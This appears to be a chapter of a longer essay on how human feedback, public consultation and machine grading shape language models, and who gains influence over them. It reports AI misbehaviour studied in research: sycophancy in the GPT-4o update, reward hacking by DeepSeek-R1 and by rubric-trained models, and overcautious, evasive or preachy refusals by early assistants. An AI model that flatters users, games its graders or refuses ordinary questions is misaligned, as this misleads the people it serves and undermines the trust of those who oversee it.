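The raters judged how well an answer served a request, and a model can improve at that without learning anything new about the world. Ouyang and colleagues also ran standard tests with fixed answers. The table gives some of their scores from prompts with no worked examples, where a higher score is better.

| Test | GPT-3, 1.3 billion | InstructGPT, 1.3 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion | InstructGPT, 175 billion |
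|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag: choosing a sensible continuation | 54.9 | 55.2 | 78.1 | 80.7 |
| SQuADv2: answering from a passage | 52.0 | 45.5 | 64.3 | 59.9 |
| DROP: reasoning about numbers in a passage | 17.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 | 15.2 |
| Translating French to English | 30.7 | 25.8 | 38.9 | 34.3 |

Raters preferred the small InstructGPT's answers to the large GPT-3's, but the small InstructGPT does much worse on all four tests. Feedback training hardly changed the small model's HellaSwag score and lowered the other three scores at both sizes. Some of the decline may come from phrasing, because three of the tests reward closeness to a reference answer. OpenAI limited the losses by adding a third term to the reinforcement learning objective, which rewards the model for still predicting some of GPT-3's original pretraining text well.

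Feedback did improve some things that matter to users. On tasks that required sticking to a supplied text, InstructGPT made up facts in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On questions that invite common misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, though the 1.3-billion-parameter version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

Model size mattered even more in an experiment on written feedback. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested whether models could use a comment to remove offensive words from a sentence. GPT-3's accuracy rose from 1.0% with about 350 million parameters to 38.5% with 175 billion. Accuracy for InstructGPT, which was also trained on human preferences, rose from 1.6% to 35.6%, so the preference training made little difference to this skill.

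The InstructGPT result is good evidence that feedback shapes behaviour in ways customers will notice, but weak evidence that feedback can replace compute in building a model, because nearly all of InstructGPT's knowledge came from pretraining.

### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) went further and asked whether developers needed preference data at all. They trained LLaMA, a pretrained model from Meta with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 example conversations, without comparisons or reinforcement learning. Most of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the researchers wrote 200 of the answers themselves. By the usual rule, 15 passes through this data take about 0.05 petaflop/s-days, less than a thousandth of what InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used.

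Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 requests with those of other models. They rated LIMA's answer as good or better 65% of the time against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, and 43% of the time against GPT-4. The researchers took this as support for their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, the idea that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use.

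The comparison with DaVinci003 is inconclusive because the two models had different pretraining. In a cleaner comparison, raters tended to prefer LIMA to the same LLaMA model trained on 52,000 automatically generated examples. In tests on a smaller model, using up to 16 times as many examples from one source did not improve results, but filtering them for quality did. Adding 30 conversations to LIMA's training data raised the share of excellent replies in longer chats from 45% to 76%.

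LIMA was less dependable than a commercial product. It responded safely to only six of ten requests with malicious intent, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could easily produce a weak answer. A company serving millions of people has to care about those cases, and a thousand training examples can't cover many of them.

Since then, the K2 team has post-trained its model without a separate stage for human comparisons, while Anthropic still pays for them. A developer can apparently make a capable model without such a stage, but the K2 results don't show how much better the model would have been with one. They also give little support to the idea that a thousand examples are enough, because the team used a vast number of demonstrations.

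If LIMA is even partly right, people who supply ordinary feedback gain little power by withholding it, since a research team can write or collect enough examples to get started. Anyone who has a model's weights can also shape it cheaply. Meta's researchers had LLaMA's weights, but a customer using GPT-3 through OpenAI's interface could not have repeated the InstructGPT experiment without that model's weights, however many raters they hired.

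### Whose judgement it was

OpenAI found its InstructGPT contractors through the freelancing platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It screened them on how well they recognised sensitive material and answered delicate requests, and on how often they agreed with the researchers' rankings, with a rough cut-off of 75% for agreement.

Stiennon and colleagues had openly described this arrangement in 2020. They defined a good summary by their own judgement and hired contractors because they didn't have time to make all the comparisons themselves. They dismissed the contractors who performed worst. The rest agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another.

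The InstructGPT researchers also wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. During training, they told contractors to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluation they told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The researchers suspected that they had caused InstructGPT to hedge needlessly by telling contractors to reward humility. For example, when someone asked what would happen if a cannonball hit a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it.

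Even with shared instructions, contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. OpenAI usually paid for one opinion per comparison, so it often couldn't tell when another contractor would have disagreed. The reward model then turned these choices into a single scale, which can't represent two groups who want different answers.

Individual contractors had almost no bargaining power. Ouyang and colleagues divided them into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted the choices of people in their training groups 72.4% of the time, and of people in the group left out of training 69.6% of the time. OpenAI could probably have replaced a fifth of its contractors without much effect on the model. Replacing all 40 at once would have been harder, but the work required only a screening test and some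 training.

Customers also had some influence, because their requests determined which tasks the model was trained on. They weren't representative of the public, since OpenAI had admitted most of them from a waiting list that began with its own employees' contacts, and more than 96% of the training data was in English.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues measured which Americans' opinions the resulting models reflected in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys to nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs, then compared the answers with those of 60 demographic groups. On their scale, a score of 1 means a model spreads its answers across the options exactly as a group does. If everyone in a group chose the first of four options, ranging from "a great deal" to "not at all", and the model always chose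 the second, the score would be 0.67.

The answers of OpenAI's pretrained model davinci were closest to the opinions of moderates and people on low incomes. Those of text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, were closest to the opinions of liberals and people on high incomes. Text-davinci-003 matched every political group less well than davinci did, but its score was 0.11 lower for very conservative people and only 0.05 lower for liberals. Much of the decline came from lost variety, because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, as if every member of a group held the group's most common opinion. On religion, its answers were still closest to those of conservatives.

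It is unclear how much the contractors' own views shaped the models' opinions. Of the 19 contractors who answered an OpenAI survey, none was 65 or older and 89% had a degree, and Santurkar and colleagues found that the models matched older Americans poorly. But the most common nationalities in the survey were Filipino and Bangladeshi, so it is hard to trace a model's views on American politics to the contractors' own. OpenAI's instructions could have had as much influence, or more. Santurkar and colleagues warn that their results can't identify the cause, because the data and workers behind OpenAI's commercial models were not public. AI21's feedback-trained model kept roughly the same leanings as its pretrained ones, which suggests that the shift depends on how a company collects and uses feedback.

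The InstructGPT researchers did not claim that they, their contractors or their customers were the right people to decide. As one remedy, they suggested a model that could adopt the preferences of different groups on request. Santurkar and colleagues tried something similar by prompting models to answer as a member of a particular group. Most models' answers moved somewhat closer to the group's, but the gaps between groups remained. Other projects soon tried to involve the public earlier by asking people what rules a model should follow.

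## 2023 to 2026: attempts to let the wider public shape models

About 40 contractors changed how InstructGPT behaved without needing a data centre. A much larger and more varied group could presumably do the same, which would spread influence over AI well beyond the companies that have the chips. Since 2023, several projects have tried this with volunteers, survey panels and ordinary product users. The projects differ a good deal in how much of what people wanted ended up in a model.

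### Volunteers write the training data

OpenAssistant was the most independent of these projects. More than 13,500 volunteers used a public website to write both sides of example conversations, rate one another's messages and rank competing replies. In *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) released 161,443 messages in 35 languages, with 461,292 ratings, for anyone to use. They objected that a few laboratories had a monopoly on good feedback data, and hoped to open up research on how models should behave.

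The volunteers largely moderated one another's contributions. They earned points when others ranked their replies highly, and the site removed messages that several people marked as spam. Moderators also had a "Trollboard", which listed the users who attracted the most complaints. When volunteers ranked the same replies differently, the organisers used a voting method to combine the rankings.

The team then trained three existing models on the conversations. The table compares the results with ChatGPT on automatic tests, where higher is better.

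| Model | General language tests, before | General language tests, after | Chat rating | Programming problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 12 billion parameters | 60.3 | 60.3 | 997 | 10% |
| Falcon, 40 billion parameters | 72.3 | 74.0 | 1,192 | 9% |
| LLaMA, 30 billion parameters, with reinforcement learning | not given | 68.5 | 1,068 | 15% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | not given | not given | 1,110 | 72% |

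A model trained on the volunteers' data beat ChatGPT on the chat rating but solved an eighth as many programming problems. As with InstructGPT, feedback improved conversation much more than underlying ability. Reinforcement learning helped less consistently than it had at OpenAI. Kilcher and colleagues suspect this is because their reward models learned from rankings of human-written replies, whereas OpenAI's contractors had ranked the model's own answers.

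Anyone could join, but the contributors were not representative of the public. Among the 270 who answered a survey, 89.1% were men and the median age was 26. A few very active users also supplied a large share of the data.

No company could veto what the volunteers wrote. But the volunteers relied on other organisations for pretrained models, and Meta's licence for LLaMA ruled out commercial use. Redmond AI donated the compute for training, while Stability AI and Hugging Face donated compute for running the models. The volunteers also had no leverage over the large developers, because they had released their work under a licence that lets anyone use it.

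For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk and colleagues sought a better mix of people by recruiting 1,500 English speakers from many countries, including samples that matched the British and American censuses. They concentrated on controversial topics where people from different cultures were likely to disagree. Each rating is linked to a detailed, pseudonymous profile of the rater, so a developer can see which groups disagree and train on one group's ratings, or give several groups equal weight, instead of merging everyone's choices into a single scale. But PRISM changes a model only if a developer decides to use it, and the developer also decides how much weight a minority gets.

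### A constitution by vote

Ratings show which answers people like, but not what rules they want a model to follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked Americans for those rules directly. They planned to use the results in Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model judge answers against written principles. Changing the principles would therefore change the training signal.

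For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, because an early trial without this filter had produced poor data. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything that a constitution couldn't achieve. For example, the researchers dropped the statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no way to do so.

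A simple count of votes would have let a large group outvote a smaller one every time. The researchers therefore used an algorithm to sort participants into groups that tended to vote alike, which produced two groups of 708 and 386 people. They then scored each statement by multiplying the groups' levels of agreement:

Score = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

If everyone in the larger group and 70% of the smaller group agree with a statement, about 89% of all participants support it, but its score is 1 × 0.70 = 0.70. A statement that 86% of each group agrees with has fewer supporters but a higher score, 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second statement would have entered the constitution. The researchers chose this cut-off to get 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.

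*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, objects that this process is still a kind of majority rule. The objection only partly holds, because the scoring method let either group block a statement it strongly disliked. A minority too small or scattered for the algorithm to identify as a group had no such protection.

The researchers reworded each statement as an instruction, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same, so any systematic difference between the models should come from the constitutions.

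The public constitution and Anthropic's shared about half their ideas. The public one put more emphasis on impartiality and on being accessible to people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias than the model trained on Anthropic's on all nine dimensions of a standard test, with a particularly large improvement for disability. It scored 72.3% on general knowledge, compared with 72.4% for the other model, and 85.6% on school mathematics, compared with 85.2%. Paid raters found the two about equally helpful. They slightly favoured the model with Anthropic's constitution on harmlessness, by a 22-point rating gap that corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons.

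The public constitution did not make the model's political opinions more like the public's. Huang and colleagues gave both models Santurkar and colleagues' opinion test, and the model with the public constitution matched every political group two or three percentage points less closely than the model with Anthropic's constitution. It declined to give an opinion more often, probably because participants had asked for impartiality. This isn't necessarily a failure, since people may want a chatbot to stay neutral even on questions where they have firm views. The model was more forthcoming on questions of fact. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists agree that it was real, while the model with Anthropic's constitution refused to answer.

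Anthropic published the public constitution but had no obligation to adopt it. The company later added a principle encouraging respect for disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, and credited this research for it. This changed a commercial product, but the principle was a small part of a list of 95 ideas. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic calls its own document "the final authority on our vision for Claude".

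### Thumbs-up and the flattering GPT-4o

People who use a chatbot also shape it, often without thinking of themselves as participants. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentioned "subtle changes to the way it responds". By 27 April, the company could see that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

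Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI gave a fuller explanation on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During reinforcement learning, the company combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users can also favour answers that agree with them.

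OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In a hypothetical example, the main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher overall, by 0.74 to 0.66. If it has 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68, and training starts to favour flattery even though the individual scores haven't changed.

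The ratings were probably not the only cause. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI called its account an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed only the ratings.

Several expert testers told OpenAI before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests had good results, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI sided with the users over its testers, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It promised to test for sycophancy in future and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics looked good.

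This is strong evidence that mass feedback can quickly change a model's behaviour, but much weaker evidence that the public controls the result. Someone who clicks thumbs-up on a kind answer is reacting to one conversation, not voting for a model that flatters everybody. The public also complained about the update, and OpenAI thanked people for speaking up. But the company decided which of these signals to follow, first when it released the update and then when it withdrew it. In February 2026 it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

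### Who gets the votes from Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena collects public judgements of AI models outside any one company's product. Anyone can enter a request, read answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. The site turns these votes into a public leaderboard, which gives developers a reason to train models that the site's visitors will like.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that some developers had a large advantage over others on Chatbot Arena. Some privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best score, which the site allowed under an undisclosed policy. This can raise a score without improving the model. If a developer tests ten equally good versions, and each score is typically off by about 10 points through chance, the best of the ten will appear about 15 points better than it is, on average.

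The site also showed visitors companies' closed models more often than open ones, and removed open models more often. Each time a model appears, its developer can collect another request and judgement. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of the data, 68 times as much as leading academic and non-profit laboratories combined.

To find out how much this mattered, Singh and colleagues trained models with a fixed budget and varied the share of Arena data. Adding a moderate amount raised scores on ArenaHard, a test of similar requests, by an estimated 112%, so a model that would have scored 20% might score about 42%. The same data did little for other tasks. The experiment shows that access to the votes helps a developer win more votes, but not that it produces a better model in general. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such leaderboards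 measure how persuasive an answer is to a typical user, a weakness similar to the one behind GPT-4o's flattery.

Volunteers cast the votes, but most of the resulting data goes to companies that already have the most compute. A company that can afford to train and test many versions of a model collects more feedback than a university that can afford only one. Opening feedback to everyone can therefore strengthen the companies that were already ahead, unless the organisers share the data equally.

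### The public and OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI has also asked people more directly what they want. In 2023 it offered ten $100,000 grants to teams that would test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. It later sought input on the Model Spec, a public document that describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) includes some changes informed by pilot studies with about 1,000 people.

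OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a larger attempt. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed five to 20 requests on sensitive subjects. They ranked four possible answers to each request and explained their choices. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, which the participants didn't read, and looked for places where the two rankings differed.

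Members of the public agreed with GPT-5 Thinking's reading of OpenAI's Model Spec about 80% of the time. This figure probably makes the Spec look somewhat closer to public opinion than it is, because OpenAI had already trained the model on data about human preferences, so it may have read popular opinions into vague rules. The disagreements were mainly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

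Researchers and a reasoning model turned these disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. It did not adopt two other changes that participants supported. One would have allowed more political content tailored to particular people, which OpenAI thought could enable large-scale manipulation. OpenAI postponed the other, which would have allowed erotica for consenting adults, until it had done more research.

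OpenAI had a reasonable case for rejecting participants' view on political targeting, because someone comparing four answers can't see what would happen if a campaign sent a different message to each of a million voters. However, the company could use the same reasoning to reject almost any view from this kind of study. OpenAI also acknowledged that it hadn't asked participants whether the final changes matched what they meant. It credited the exercise with several improvements in its September 2025 update to the Model Spec.

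In January 2026 OpenAI released a successor, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which is meant to record why people prefer an answer. It uses the same pool of about 1,000 participants, who had rated criteria for a good answer and could add their own. The full dataset has about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests and includes criteria that conflict. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, for instance, one criterion is that the answer should leave out religious commentary, and another is that it should give the Islamic context. A shorter version keeps up to four popular and compatible criteria for each request, so it tends to reflect the dominant views.

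Hitzig and colleagues then tested whether the criteria could predict people's choices between new answers. They recruited 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before. The answer with the higher score won a little over 60% of individual comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking about 75% of the time, because averaging removes much of the disagreement between individuals. A developer could train a model on criteria like these, but the researchers present them as a way to study and debate model behaviour. They also stress that the criteria represent the views of the participants, "not OpenAI".

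### Consultation without a veto

A company can consult as many people as it likes and still do what it had planned. Austin (2026) complains in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that a handful of executives and officials are making high-stakes decisions about AI without political accountability. Consultation doesn't change that if the same executives can reject the result. Participants would also gain almost no leverage by withholding their feedback. If all 1,000 people in OpenAI's study had walked out, the company could have recruited others or carried on without them.

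Companies also choose what to ask the public. Anthropic asked its panel for rules for a chatbot, and OpenAI asked people to rank answers to requests it had selected. Neither company asked participants about pausing AI development. Austin cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction while safeguards are put in place.

The best reply is that published rules restrain a company even when the public can't enforce them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that such rules force a company to make its changes explicit. For example, OpenAI promises in the Model Spec never to use system messages in ChatGPT to make the model less objective on purpose. To slant answers this way, the company would have to remove the promise in public or secretly break it. Journalists, customers and regulators would then have something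 definite to hold against it. OpenAI has also released tests that compare its models' behaviour with the Spec. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that Constitutional AI has a similar advantage, because the public can debate written principles much more easily than thousands of choices by paid workers.

The GPT-4o episode is a test of this reply, because the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the update. The rule didn't prevent the release because the company wasn't checking for sycophancy. It was more useful afterwards, because OpenAI could hardly defend the flattery as a matter of taste when it had published a rule against it, and the company cited that rule in explaining its mistake. So published rules do constrain a company, but mainly through embarrassment and usually after the fact. OpenAI's staff still approve every change to the Spec, and they could remove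 a rule that became inconvenient.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of both AI laboratories and national governments. A company could not choose the assembly's questions or edit its answers, but the assembly would need someone else to make the laboratories comply. Governments can do that, as the United States showed when it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models in June 2026. The companies that rent out the chips can also do it to some extent.

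## 2022 to 2026: machine feedback and automatic grading replace many human judgements

While companies consulted the public about how models should behave, they also found ways to train models with fewer human judgements. In ordinary RLHF, a developer that changes its mind about good behaviour has to collect new comparisons. Anthropic had this problem with an early assistant. Its workers had favoured evasive answers to harmful requests, so the assistant learned to refuse controversial questions and sometimes stayed evasive for the rest of the conversation. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model following written principles could judge harm instead of the workers.

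### How Constitutional AI works

The method starts with an assistant that Anthropic has already trained on human comparisons to be helpful, but not to avoid harm. Researchers give it requests that are likely to provoke harmful answers. Asked how to break into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the assistant names an app. The researchers then ask it to criticise its answer according to one of 16 principles, picked at random, and to rewrite it. The new answer advises against this because it would invade the neighbour's privacy. The assistant criticises and rewrites its answer four times for each request, and the researchers train a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

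In the second stage, the newly trained model writes two answers to each harmful request. Another model judges them by a principle, such as choosing the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The probability it assigns to each answer becomes the label, so a narrow preference counts for less than a strong one. A reward model learns from these labels, and the rest of the training is the same as in RLHF.

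People still did a lot of the work. The reward model learned from 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, 43% of the total, and 182,831 machine comparisons about harm. Workers wrote 42,496 of the provocative requests, and a model generated the rest by imitating examples. The researchers wrote the principles in a way they call "fairly ad hoc", and thought a wider group should revise them in future.

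Workers judged the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human labels, at a given level of helpfulness. But the test somewhat favoured the new method. Its workers were instructed to prefer answers that explained an objection over answers that dodged the question, whereas the workers who produced the older human labels had only looked for the more harmless answer. The experiment therefore shows that written principles can produce the behaviour a developer wants, but not that a model judges harm better than people with the same instructions.

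Too much Constitutional AI training made the model preachy, and it began answering hostile questions with "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers reduced the problem by rewriting some of the principles. Correcting it with human labels could have taken thousands of new judgements. Constitutional AI thus moves influence from the workers who compare answers to the few people who write the principles.

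### Comparing AI feedback with human feedback

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google compared human feedback with AI feedback under equal conditions, which Anthropic hadn't done. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. They trained one reward model on human comparisons and another on a language model's comparisons of the same kind of answers. Because language models can favour whichever answer comes first, the researchers had theirs judge every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

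Human evaluators preferred summaries from the AI-feedback model to those of the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the human-feedback model. For helpful dialogue the figures were 63% and 64%, and neither difference was statistically significant. On requests that might lead to harm, evaluators rated 88% of the AI-feedback model's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the human-feedback model and 64% for the starting model. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

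The AI judge was much larger than the model in training, so the smaller model's gains might have come from the larger model's ability. But when the judge was the same size as the model in training, people still preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time. In one dialogue experiment, the judge was the starting model itself, and evaluators preferred the trained version 66% of the time.

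Human judgements were still useful for checking the AI judge. Lee and colleagues chose the judge's instructions by measuring how often it agreed with people on 3,000 to 4,000 examples per task. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, describes methods that combine plentiful but biased AI labels with a small number of good human ones, so developers who use them still depend on people, but on far fewer of them. Anthropic, the company that did the most to start replacing human judgements, was still paying for human comparisons in 2026.

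### DeepSeek and rewards that need no judge

For some tasks, a developer doesn't need human preferences because a program can check the answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek relied on such checks to train R1-Zero, the first of two models described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without first training it on example answers. An answer to a mathematics problem earned 1 point if it matched the known result and 0 if it didn't. For programming problems, a program ran the model's code against tests. A smaller set of rules rewarded the model for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format.

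DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares several answers to the same question. Each answer gets an advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i. Suppose the model gives four answers and two are correct, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5, and the standard deviation is also 0.5 because every reward is 0.5 away from the mean. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. Training then makes the words of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely.

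If only one of the four answers is correct, it gets about +1.73 and the others about −0.58 each, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every answer equals the average and the model learns nothing from correctness. The developer therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

R1-Zero gave 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every training step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers in total. Grading them by hand at one a minute would have taken 44 years of full-time work. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Some of these problems could have been in the pretraining data, but R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on a Chinese olympiad that took place after that data ended.

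DeepSeek put the total cost at $294,000, assuming each chip rented for $2 an hour. R1-Zero accounts for $202,000 of this, the finished R1 model for $82,000, and preparing example answers for $10,000. The total excludes staff, earlier experiments and pretraining, so a newcomer without a pretrained model could not have repeated the result for $294,000. The underlying model had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion of its parameters for each one. By the usual rule, that took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, more than five times as many as Chinchilla.

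### What people still supplied to R1

R1-Zero was good at mathematics, but its answers were unpleasant to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. DeepSeek made R1 by adding example answers, ordinary writing tasks and a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and safety. The table compares the two models' scores, in percent.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
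|---|---|---|
| American Invitational Mathematics Examination, 2024 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval: following instructions about format | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0: a model's preference between answers | 24.7 | 87.6 |

Almost all of R1's ability in mathematics and science came from pretraining and automatic grading. The later stages mainly changed how it answered, much as human feedback did for InstructGPT, but an earlier DeepSeek model made the 66,000 helpfulness comparisons instead of people. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training with them led the model to exploit the reward model. In one test, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's programming got worse.

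Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural style. A language model then imitated their versions to produce more examples, and people checked the results. DeepSeek also wrote the safety guidelines used to label 106,000 answers.

The problems also came largely from people. They included 26,000 mathematics questions from exams and competitions, 17,000 programming contest problems, and 8,000 real software bugs from the code-sharing site GitHub. Contest sites keep their tests private, so DeepSeek had a model write new ones and kept only the tests that passed known correct solutions and failed known wrong ones. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it found them too hard to check.

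DeepSeek concluded that reasoning depends on hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute, not on large-scale human annotation. It was right about annotation, but the model also relied on human writing. Its pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, so it could already produce some plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning selected the ones that worked. The people who wrote that material contributed a lot to the result, but they couldn't have prevented it by withdrawing in 2025.

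### Work that no program can check

A program can't determine whether a short story is moving or medical advice is complete. This limits automatic grading considerably, because open-ended requests made up 56.4% of use in a 2025 study cited in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026). DeepSeek had no reliable reward for tasks like writing, so it used human-annotated supervised examples and kept reinforcement learning short.

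Developers have since turned to rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a good answer should meet. A language model checks the answer against each criterion, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria. Suppose a rubric has an essential criterion worth 1.0, an important one worth 0.7 and an optional one worth 0.3. An answer that meets only the essential and optional criteria gets 1.3 / 2.0 = 0.65.

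In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI, which sells training data, tested how much the rubrics depend on people. They trained a small model to answer medical questions. The table gives its scores on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians.

| What the model learned from | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
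| An AI judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| An AI judge's comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that AI wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that AI wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

AI could write a rubric about as well as people could if it had a good reference answer to work from. Without one, the score fell by almost four points. A developer could therefore save specialists' time by asking them only for answers and having a model write the criteria, though some of the reference answers may themselves have come from stronger models.

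These gains may be partly illusory. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, another team at Scale AI, trained models with a weak AI grader and had three much stronger models check its decisions. Early in training on medical questions, all three rejected 39% of the criteria that the weak grader had newly marked as met. By the end they rejected 65%. The weak grader's most common error was to mark a criterion as met when the answer satisfied only one of its two requirements. This grader was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used both to train their models and to score them.

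With a stronger grader, the share of wrongly credited criteria stayed between 15% and 21%, but the rubrics themselves were still flawed. Judges who used them preferred the trained model, while judges who saw only the answers preferred the original. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant, probably because most criteria rewarded an answer for including something. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and excessive length among the other ways models exploit such graders. GPT-4o's users had also rewarded flattery, so replacing people with a model doesn't remove that weakness.

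Motwani and colleagues had more success with fiction. Their method relies on the fact that recognising a good story is easier than writing one. A frozen copy of the original model compares pairs of stories, starting with one criterion and adding another every 100 training steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, so the model in training has less time to learn how to exploit any one of them. People preferred the trained model's stories to the original's 70.5% of the time, although the researchers collected no new human judgements for training. A model trained with a fixed rubric stopped improving much earlier. The experiment used a small model with 4 billion parameters, and improving on the original model's stories is much easier than satisfying an editor.

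People are also still better than AI at deciding what is worth testing. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta (2026) asked an AI agent to create difficult tests for other research agents. The test that the agent designed alone was far too easy for Claude Opus 5, which scored 98.0 out of 100. On a test of whether authors had properly answered reviewers' criticisms, Claude scored 83.1 when a person gave the agent a one-sentence goal, and 65.9 when a person wrote detailed instructions and chose the source material.

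Each test had only ten tasks, and the agent working alone chose a different subject, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Detailed instructions helped less in a second subject, where the scores were 90.7 and 84.4. Li and colleagues expect the results to change as models improve. For now, good direction from a few specialists seems to help much more than a general statement of what people want.

### Bargaining power when people are no longer needed

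Refusing to work gives workers bargaining power only while somebody needs their work. The contractors who compared outputs for OpenAI's InstructGPT could at least have delayed it by all refusing. If a model can make the same comparisons, a developer can keep training even during a mass refusal by using more compute. Machine feedback therefore weakens feedback workers' bargaining position and makes chips more useful to whoever has them.

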